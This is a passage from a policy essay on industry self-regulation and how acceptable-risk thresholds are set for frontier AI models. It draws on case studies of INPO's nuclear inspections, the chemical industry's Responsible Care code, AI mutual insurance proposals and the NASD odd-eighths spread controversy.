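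If somebody else sets the threshold, the problem of cheap talk returns, because the company gains by understating the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that thresholds tied to important decisions may encourage artificially low estimates of risk. Suppose the 1 per cent is the product of a 20 per cent chance that somebody attempts an attack with the model, a 50 per cent chance that the model gives them real help and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. If the company lowers those figures to 17, 42 and 8 per cent, the result is 0.57 per cent, and the model passes. An outsider would struggle to prove any of the three changes wrong.

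### Choices inside a technical standard

Some industries state their thresholds openly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, and notes that the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets it. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly use levels of model capability instead, which do not directly express how likely or severe the harm would be.

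A standard can contain a threshold without stating it. Suppose an AI standard requires testers to attack a model's safeguards and passes the model if every attack fails. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of attacks would succeed, the testers need 59 failed attacks. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent would succeed, they need 498, and raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases that to 766. The number of attacks will look like a technical detail in an annex, and an expert can calculate it correctly, but somebody has to choose the acceptable success rate and the confidence level.

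Suppose that the testers have made only 100 attacks and all of them failed. Whether the model passes then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must show that fewer than 0.6 per cent of attacks would succeed, the model fails, because 100 failed attacks rule out only success rates above about 3 per cent. If the regulator must show that the rate is higher than 0.6 per cent, the model passes, because no attack has succeeded. Further facts about the model would not settle who should have the burden.

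The choice of which harms to test has a similar effect. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability tests are poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, so a model could pass every capability test and still discriminate. They also find that companies tend to judge each risk separately and often don't specify how to add them up. Ten independent risks of 0.5 per cent would each pass a limit of 0.6 per cent, but together they create a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one accident. A standard that allows each model to be slightly riskier than the one before can also permit a large total increase over several releases.

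Even established methods for setting acceptable risk can favour the company. Ziosi and colleagues describe one called risk-bearing capacity, which bases the limit on how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. In the release example, that method would count the company's $20 billion and leave out the other $480 billion.

Outsiders can challenge the company's standard only if they know what it is and how it was applied. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, such as those about making biological weapons, but they rarely apply to the pass mark or the number of attacks. If the company publishes only the word "passed" and not the 1 per cent, outsiders have to accept its threshold because they can't compare the result with their own.

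If a standard avoids such questions, someone still has to answer them. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the European standards on accuracy will probably focus on procedure and leave key value-laden choices to the companies that provide the systems, subject to later legal assessment by enforcement agencies.

### Who gains and who loses from a standard

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, examines three private bodies that write rules for the world economy. The International Accounting Standards Board sets rules for company accounts, and ISO and IEC together produce about 85 per cent of international product standards. Governments handed over much of this work partly because they lacked the expertise, so these bodies are a large-scale test of the expertise argument.

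Büthe and Mattli found that common standards bring benefits, including more trade, cheaper goods and wider choice for consumers. But the costs fall unevenly. A firm whose products already match the new standard pays little, while a competitor may have to redesign its products, replace its machinery or pay for somebody else's patents. Some firms stop making the product or close. Companies therefore fight over the details, and *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), the researchers' own summary in The Regulatory Review, describes the result as politics "conducted in technical language".

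From surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, they concluded that American interests tended to prevail in accounting and European interests in product standards. They attributed this to the winning side's organisation. Its national or regional bodies learned early what was on the agenda and presented a single position. This explanation does not depend on which side was technically right.

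An earlier chapter, *Standards for global markets* (2010), describes a blunter case from 1986, when a Japanese product safety association adopted a design standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. Japan's new ski industry had requested the standard, and the stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. The chapter also notes that consumer, labour and environmental groups may take part in writing standards, but non-commercial interests tend to be underrepresented.

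Most of the conflicts that Büthe and Mattli measured were between firms or between countries, so their evidence better supports the claim that technical standards are not neutral than the claim that industry wins at the public's expense. It also suggests that companies sometimes want strict rules. A large AI company might favour a strict, expensive test that it already runs but its smaller rivals cannot afford. The public could then get a safer model, fewer companies to choose from, or an expensive test that isn't useful.

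### How far liability, reputation and conscience close the gap

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that $20 billion understates what an accident would cost the company, because victims could sue. The company's threshold would fall to society's 0.6 per cent if it had to bear about $167 billion, a third of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, its threshold would be 0.2 per cent, stricter than society's, because it collects only a third of the benefits. In principle, then, liability can make the two thresholds match even if victims recover only part of their losses.

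However, the company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have. If they have $60 billion between them, the threshold is 1.7 per cent, and the company still releases the model. Victims would also have to trace the harm to the model and show that the company was at fault. Büthe and Mattli note that fear of liability leads firms to follow standards that define best practice, even when no law requires them to. If a court judges a company's care by a best-practice standard that the industry wrote, the company has helped to set the limits of its own liability.

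Reputation works in the same way as liability but usually puts less at stake, because a company can lose no more than the value of its future business. If lost customers add $30 billion to the original $20 billion, the company's threshold falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. An accident can also hurt competitors, through public distrust or hurried legislation, so an industry body has more reason to be careful than any one member. If competitors would lose another $40 billion, the threshold for the industry as a whole is 1.1 per cent, which is much lower but still not quite low enough to stop the release.

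The reply from conscience is stronger than one might expect. Suppose the employees who write the company's rule value a dollar gained or lost by somebody else at 29 cents of the company's money. They will then refuse a release if the risk is above 1 per cent. At 50 cents, their threshold is 0.77 per cent. Ordinary decency would therefore close most of the gap, provided that these employees actually make the decision and that neither their stock nor a competitor's progress changes their minds.

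Even public-minded employees can value a release differently from the public. An engineer who expects AI to cure diseases might sincerely put society's gain at $6 billion instead of $3 billion. That estimate doubles society's threshold to 1.2 per cent, which permits the release. Weinberg quotes the political theorist Harold Laski's warning that an expert's judgements on human problems carry "a scheme of values which has no special validity about it".

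Defenders can also point out that a government would not necessarily choose 0.6 per cent. A government that wanted to stay ahead of a rival country might count an extra $5 billion in prestige and ignore $300 billion of harm abroad, which gives a threshold of 4 per cent, almost as lax as the company's. An official who expects blame for an accident but no credit for a useful product might refuse nearly everything. This reply does not lower the company's threshold, but it means moving the decision to a government may not bring the threshold much closer to society's.

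Weinberg's comparison of American and Soviet nuclear reactors suggests that public access to the debate affects how much emphasis safety receives. Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shells, which are meant to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident. Soviet engineers insisted that such an accident was not credible, and that a shell would not work if the accident were bad enough. The Soviet public had no automatic right to see the relevant information or join the discussion. In the United States, critics could challenge reactor designs at licensing hearings, and an influential advisory committee also pressed for safety. Weinberg admitted that open debate made remote accidents sound more likely than they were, and that American designers had added one safety system on top of another. He still thought the extra emphasis on safety,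 which he attributed partly to public participation, was an advantage.

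## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two industries that wrote their own rules after an accident

In 1979, seven years after Weinberg praised the American emphasis on reactor safety, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted the federal regulator to prescribe strict standards, and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care.

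Both industries held that insiders knew best how to run their plants, and both had just seen how badly an accident could hurt them. INPO, the nuclear operators' program, became the most admired example of industry self-regulation. According to the best statistical studies, members of Responsible Care, the chemical makers' program, polluted more than similar companies that never joined, though they may have had fewer accidents. Companies in both industries understood their own plants, so expertise can't explain why the results were so different.

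### How INPO inspects and grades reactors

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's methods in detail. The commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant, and included watching operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on completing them.

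INPO had no trouble finding inspectors who understood reactors, because it matched the industry's salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, more than the $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI.

INPO grades every site from 1 (the best) to 5. A 5 means a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One chief executive told researchers that this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

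### Why utilities care about each other's plants

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, gives the classic explanation of why this pressure works. Officials described an industry in which, before 1979, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Three Mile Island taught the utilities that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and they united against what Rees called "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

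The utilities also share the financial cost of accidents. The pro-nuclear writer Devanney points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, effectively makes them insurers of one another. They insure their own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. Plants with better INPO grades pay lower premiums, though NEIL's staff may view the grades only at INPO's office and may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, but none had left by 2011.

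A hypothetical example shows why a mutual insurer needs the grades. Suppose 26 equal utilities insure one another fully, and an accident would cost $2.6 billion. One utility could spend $52 million on a repair that lowers its chance of an accident by four percentage points. The repair would save the group an expected $104 million, but the utility's own share is only $4 million, so it doesn't make the repair. Without insurance, it would have. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. The other 25 utilities can correct it by charging the unrepaired plant an extra $104 million, which makes the repair the cheaper choice. But to do that, they need a competent inspector who finds the flaw and tells the insurer.

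The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the legal minimum for the reactors INPO oversees. It also licenses and inspects them, and can close them. INPO's stated aim is excellence rather than compliance. This arrangement resembles the one that did best in the delegation model. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

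Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the first big test of INPO's power. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. INPO arranged extra inspections and meetings and sent letters. Its president, Zack Pate, warned the utility's management that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

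The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down on 31 March 1987. Operators had been sleeping, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls, according to Three Mile Island Alert's chronology. The group's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". When INPO returned that October, it found little sign that Philadelphia Electric had held its senior managers to account. The company sent the NRC a plan for restarting the reactors, but a panel of industry figures assembled by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

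INPO knew about the problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years but could not get the company to fix them, and the reactors stopped only when the NRC used its legal power. INPO did find the problems early, and it later denied the executives the excuse that their critics did not understand nuclear plants. The oil spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout", and INPO did have some by the end. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC twice, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown order.

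### What improved, and what went unnoticed at Davis-Besse

In 2010, INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission figures on how US reactors had improved since the 1980s, which World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output in a year in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six.

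It is hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing, because every utility joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own association, NEI, credits INPO, the NRC, the utilities' own culture and rule changes that shifted attention to the most important risks. Most of these measures also benefit the owners. An INPO executive told E&E News in 2026 that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility would therefore want fewer shutdowns even if it didn't care about the public.

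A plant can also be dangerous while its performance figures are good. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, ran at 99.7 per cent of capacity in 2001, according to Kadak's MIT lecture *Operational Reactor Safety* (2008). In March 2002, workers discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through 6¾ inches of carbon steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. A stainless steel liner 3/16 of an inch thick had bulged but held, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

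NRC inspectors later found signs of the corrosion dating back to at least 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. On INPO's two-year cycle, its teams would have visited about twice in that time. Kadak's lecture lists INPO among those that failed, along with the plant's owner and the NRC. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an official task force's report, concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all neglected to follow up on earlier experience.

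The NRC did no better than INPO. It had let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection, and on one day in April 2002 it announced both that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers and that the corrosion there had reduced safety margins more than any event since 1979 (Lochbaum, 2016, *Rapid Regulator Response*). Davis-Besse is therefore a poor argument for replacing INPO with the NRC, but it does show that two inspectors can miss the same problem if both trust a plant that runs well.

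In its report on Davis-Besse, INPO blamed the owner for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might have the same problem. The public learned of this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

INPO's secrecy has survived a legal challenge. INPO had shared safety reports with the NRC since 1982, and in 1984 the NRC refused a freedom of information request for them from Critical Mass, a campaign group. Eight years later, a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) summarises the court's rule that the government need not release commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish.

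One argument for secrecy is that the reports rely on candid comments from plant employees, who might say less if a newspaper could print them. A utility might also resist a harsh grade if the grade could end up in a lawsuit or an investor's report. But secrecy also means that people living near a plant graded 4 don't know its grade, and researchers can't test whether INPO's grades predict anything. The public has to rely on the NRC to use what INPO tells it.

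### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

The Canadian chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1985, and the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted it in October 1989. The industry did not hide that reputation was a large part of the purpose. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, a researcher on corporate environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

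Every CMA member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the CMA's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

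Optimists had a reasonable argument that informal pressure would be enough. Executives from leading companies could embarrass the laggards at meetings, much as INPO did. Members could teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution, and managers who had signed a principle might come to believe in it. If these pressures worked, members should have improved faster than other companies.

Pessimists expected adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want. Suppose that lawsuits and inspections cost a known heavy polluter $10 million a year and a known clean company $2 million. Outsiders cannot tell members apart, so they treat each one as average. If the scheme has equal numbers of both, each member faces costs of $6 million. Joining therefore saves the polluter $4 million and costs the clean company an extra $4 million. If the clean companies leave, only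 polluters remain and membership loses its value. Some clean companies may stay anyway, for instance because they are so large that the industry's reputation is worth more to them than the $4 million.

### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox tested these predictions with federal data. Since 1987, US law has required larger manufacturing plants to report their toxic chemical emissions. The researchers assembled records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the others formed the comparison group.

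They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each branch of the industry each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This kept a company from scoring badly merely because it was large or made a product that nobody can make cleanly.

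In 1990, companies that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to be members of the scheme, as adverse selection predicts. So were large companies, well-known companies and those that made little besides chemicals, all of which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join over the following years or that clean ones left.

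Responsible Care apparently did not improve the weak performers it attracted, though they had the most to learn. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores, a statistically significant difference on a scale where the typical spread between companies was 0.8. After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but by less than 2 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half during the study, so members were improving too, but not because of anything that set them apart from other companies.

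King and Lenox were cautious in their conclusions. When they compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, the estimate was still negative (–0.070), but with a standard error of 0.040 it was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that changed status. Members may also have reported their emissions more conscientiously than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. The results are better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement.

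A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a stronger method and reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that chooses to join, it used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, Dow Chemical may join Responsible Care because of pressure from regulators in New Jersey, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member even though nothing has changed there. The study compared plants like that one with similar plants outside the scheme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. That increase is equal to about four years of progress for the average plant, which cut its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

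If the method worked, it ruled out adverse selection as an explanation for this result. Moral hazard could still explain it, if outsiders press a company less once it has the label and the company then makes less effort. But the method has trouble with companies that move production between plants. If Dow responded to New Jersey's regulators by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the plant there would pollute more whether or not Dow was a member. The size of the estimate also depends on the details of the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee and generally found no difference between members and non-members, though several of its analyses showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution.

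### Fewer accidents, and no gain from outside certifiers

The same economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with a similar plant outside the scheme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

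This finding suggests that Responsible Care was more than a publicity exercise. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and go unnoticed. In the terms of the release example, a chemical company bears a much larger share of the loss from an accident than of the loss from pollution, so its interest in preventing accidents is closer to the public's. INPO's record fits the same explanation, since the shutdowns it helped prevent were expensive for the utilities.

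Critics of the early scheme thought it needed independent checks. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to verify compliance. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

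*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the scheme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants emitted more than other plants throughout the period.

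A certifier can confirm that a company has a management system, with the right documents and staff, without checking whether it emits less. If the standard sets no emissions target, even an honest and skilled certifier will pass a heavy polluter. That may be why the reform did so little, although these studies could also have missed a small effect. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, had operated reactors themselves and judged how well people ran the plant.

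### What the nuclear industry had and the chemical industry lacked

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, named several differences between the two schemes. INPO covered fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and it had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning the NRC. Shared insurance also mattered. The table compares both industries with frontier AI companies in the United States.

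| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, which the CMA had never used by 2000 | No common penalty for breaking voluntary pledges |
| Exposure to another company's accident | Reputation and pooled insurance | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation |
| Competition | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
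| Public regulator | Can close a plant and hears of serious problems from INPO | Regulates pollution but does not enforce the industry's code | No agency that licenses models |

The two industries' sanctions differed more in practice than on paper. INPO can't fine anyone either, but a bad grade immediately raises a utility's insurance premium, and the NRC can close a plant. An expelled chemical company would have lost the use of a label and the services of a lobbyist. King and Lenox add that antitrust law often prevents competitors from agreeing to punish one another, which would be an obstacle for AI companies too.

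A shared reputation was evidently not enough to make chemical companies cut their pollution. Each company gained from the industry's good name whether or not it had helped earn it. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can also protect a reputation by changing what people think rather than what its members do. The CMA had existed since 1872 partly to fend off unwelcome regulation. INPO, by contrast, may not lobby for nuclear power. The oil spill commission thought this separation from lobbying so important that it wanted any safety institute for offshore drilling to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby.

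Competition affects whether companies share what they know. For most of INPO's early years, regulated utilities did not compete for customers, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers into the control room. Oil executives and officials told the commission that drilling companies would be more reluctant, because their methods were proprietary and their technology kept changing. This concern would be stronger for an AI laboratory whose main asset is knowing how to train a model.

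Coal ash storage shows the value of a public regulator most clearly. According to the commission, US electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing the ash, a toxic waste from power stations. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

A regulator can also weaken while the self-regulator it supports is doing well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an authority learns less once it has delegated a decision, and critics of the NRC have long seen something similar. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's assessments "way more intrusive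 than anything the NRC does". Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

INPO's influence over the industry has become less certain. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new firms come from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor. An adviser to one of them said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. None of the firms has operated a reactor during an accident like Three Mile Island. Insurers may still push them towards INPO, since insurers use its practices when deciding whether to cover a plant and at what price.

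### Could AI companies insure one another?

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and an accident at one could harm them all. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses the possibility of "an AI Three Mile Island" and asks whether insurance could provide some of the missing discipline. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but might profit if insurance were required.

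Trout expects the companies' own incentives to fall short. The companies are racing for market share, which each may see as a matter of survival, and a company that pays for safety research gives much of the benefit to its rivals. Many founders are overconfident. An accident could also cost more than a company can pay, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. An insurer can help with this last problem because it charges for the risk in advance, while the company still has money.

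Insurance does not always make people more careful. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and conceal information. He thinks insurers are most useful against catastrophes that harm bystanders, because a company's customers already punish it for a faulty product. He prefers an arrangement close to the nuclear industry's, in which a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. With only one insurer, nobody could gain customers by underpricing the risk. A company could not meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because that insurer would have no outside members to object to a dangerous decision.

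Trout does not expect such a mutual to form by default and wants the government to require the insurance. Nuclear utilities founded INPO themselves, but only after an accident, and the NRC already regulated them. An AI mutual would also need grades like INPO's. Until experienced inspectors can spend weeks inside each company and report candidly to the mutual, it would have to charge careful and careless developers much the same premium.

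## Stockbrokers: the self-regulator that AI companies cite as a model

American stockbrokers have policed one another under federal supervision since 1939. Their self-regulator can fine a firm or bar it from the industry, which neither INPO nor the chemical makers' association could do. The Trump administration has reportedly considered a similar body for frontier AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026).

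In the early 1990s the brokers' self-regulator, then called the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had evidence that its members were overcharging investors but did not investigate. The practice drew wide attention only in 1994, after two finance professors noticed a strange pattern in stock prices.

### Why Congress chose supervised self-regulation

Congress created the SEC in 1934, mainly to oversee the stock exchanges. Many more securities traded "over the counter", where dealers bought and sold them by telephone, away from any exchange. The 1934 law covered this business in a single section because "so little was then known concerning these markets", according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Regulation of Over-the-Counter Markets* (1938). By 1938, the SEC had registered 6,766 over-the-counter firms, while the New York Stock Exchange had 1,375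 members.

Fraud was easy to find. In 1937 the SEC sent a few lawyers and accountants to Cleveland, Detroit and the Pacific Northwest. Within months their work had produced 13 criminal convictions, 16 more indictments, and injunctions against 17 companies and 41 people.

The committee considered two remedies. Congress could enlarge the SEC, give it many more branch offices and regulate dealers' conduct in detail, or it could let associations of dealers do most of the regulating under SEC supervision. The committee preferred the associations because it expected a larger SEC to be costly, bureaucratic and rigid. Congress agreed and passed Senator Francis Maloney's bill in 1938.

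The brokers' expertise was only part of the reasoning for self-regulation. The officials who planned the 1934 law called the stock exchange a "delicate mechanism" (quoted in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*) and wanted exchanges to keep their initiative and responsibility. But when Congress found that it knew too little about the over-the-counter market, it had the SEC regulate that market and learn about it. The committee based the 1938 bill partly on what the SEC learned, so the government narrowed its knowledge gap in about four years.

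An SEC speech on the Maloney bill gave another reason for self-regulation: some "unethical and unconscionable practices" were probably beyond the reach of any statute. Experienced dealers can often recognise sharp practice that a legislator may struggle to define in advance. This is a good argument for putting dealers on disciplinary panels, provided that they want to punish such conduct.

The Maloney Act also limited what the dealers could do with their new powers. An association's rules could not fix prices, commissions or minimum profits. The SEC could block a new rule, strike down an old one or remove an association's officers. A firm could appeal any punishment to the SEC, and under the committee's bill the appeal automatically suspended the punishment.

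In exchange, an association could forbid its members to give outsiders better terms than they gave the public. Dealers earned much of their income by trading with one another at wholesale prices, so a firm outside the association would have struggled to compete. The dealers founded the NASD in 1939. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, it remained the only securities association registered under that part of the law until 2001.

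### The missing odd eighths

In 1971 the NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic market that it both owned and policed. Dealers called market makers posted the prices at which they would buy each stock (the bid) and sell it (the ask). The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread, which investors pay and market makers try to earn.

In the early 1990s most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If the best bid was $20 and the best ask was $20¼, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. A spread of one-eighth would have halved that loss. The average Nasdaq stock had 11 market makers, and some had more than 50, so one might expect at least one of them to offer the better price.

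In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) compared the best bids and asks during 1991 for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with those for 100 stocks of similar price and company size on the New York and American exchanges. Prices ending in odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞) made up more than 40 per cent of quotes on the two exchanges, but less than 16 per cent on Nasdaq. For 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, odd eighths were almost absent. When an odd-eighth quote did appear in those stocks, it lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted between 20 and 35 minutes. Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, reproduces many of these results.

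Two prices in even eighths of a dollar always differ by a multiple of 25 cents, so a stock that nobody quotes in odd eighths cannot have a spread below 25 cents, however many dealers trade it. Apple's spread was 12.5 cents for less than 2 per cent of the time and 50 cents for almost half the time.

Christie and Schultz then looked for innocent explanations. Dealers need wider spreads on stocks that are risky or hard to resell, but if costs alone set the spread, some stocks should regularly have had spreads of three-eighths of a dollar. On Nasdaq those were rarer than half-dollar spreads. Traders may also prefer round prices because they shorten bargaining, but that would not explain why odd eighths nearly vanished from some active stocks and not others. Trading volume, volatility, company size and share price did not explain the pattern either.

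A single dealer could have narrowed the spread by quoting one odd eighth, so the pattern required almost every dealer in a stock to avoid odd eighths. Christie and Schultz concluded that the dealers were probably colluding tacitly, that is, cooperating to keep prices high without necessarily having agreed to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (26 May 1994), the professors stressed that they had no conclusive proof. The NASD's chief operating officer, Richard Ketchum, told the newspaper that the study was "irresponsible" and that the NASD believed it was "slanderous".

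The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the average spread fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same one trading day later, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) reported in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* The dealers' costs can hardly have halved overnight. But newspaper coverage may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on 24 May an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads.

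### Rival experts and the evidence from tapes

Other economists proposed explanations that did not involve collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributed the pattern to preferencing, in which brokers send their orders to a favoured dealer who fills them at the best price anyone has posted. A dealer who posts a better price under this system attracts few extra orders and earns less on the orders it already has. Preferencing weakened competition and gave every dealer a reason to resent a rival who narrowed the spread.

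Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested the collusion theory on 472 stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to one of the two exchanges. After the move, spreads fell much further for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths than for the others. If the spreads on those stocks had been wide because the stocks were costly to trade, they should have stayed wide.

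Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the test with 1,044 stocks and disagreed. Many of the stocks in Barclay's comparison group already had the smallest possible spread, so their spreads could not fall. When Benston removed those stocks and 21 rarely traded ones with very wide spreads, the difference disappeared. He also cited four studies that found no sudden drop in spreads among other stocks after the publicity of May 1994. He accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices, but doubted that they had done so widely or successfully.

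Both men had worked for a party to the dispute. Barclay consulted for the investors who sued the dealers, and the NASD hired Benston in 1995 to review the original study. It did not pay for his later paper, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected. An outsider who knew only that two qualified economists disagreed would have had trouble choosing between them.

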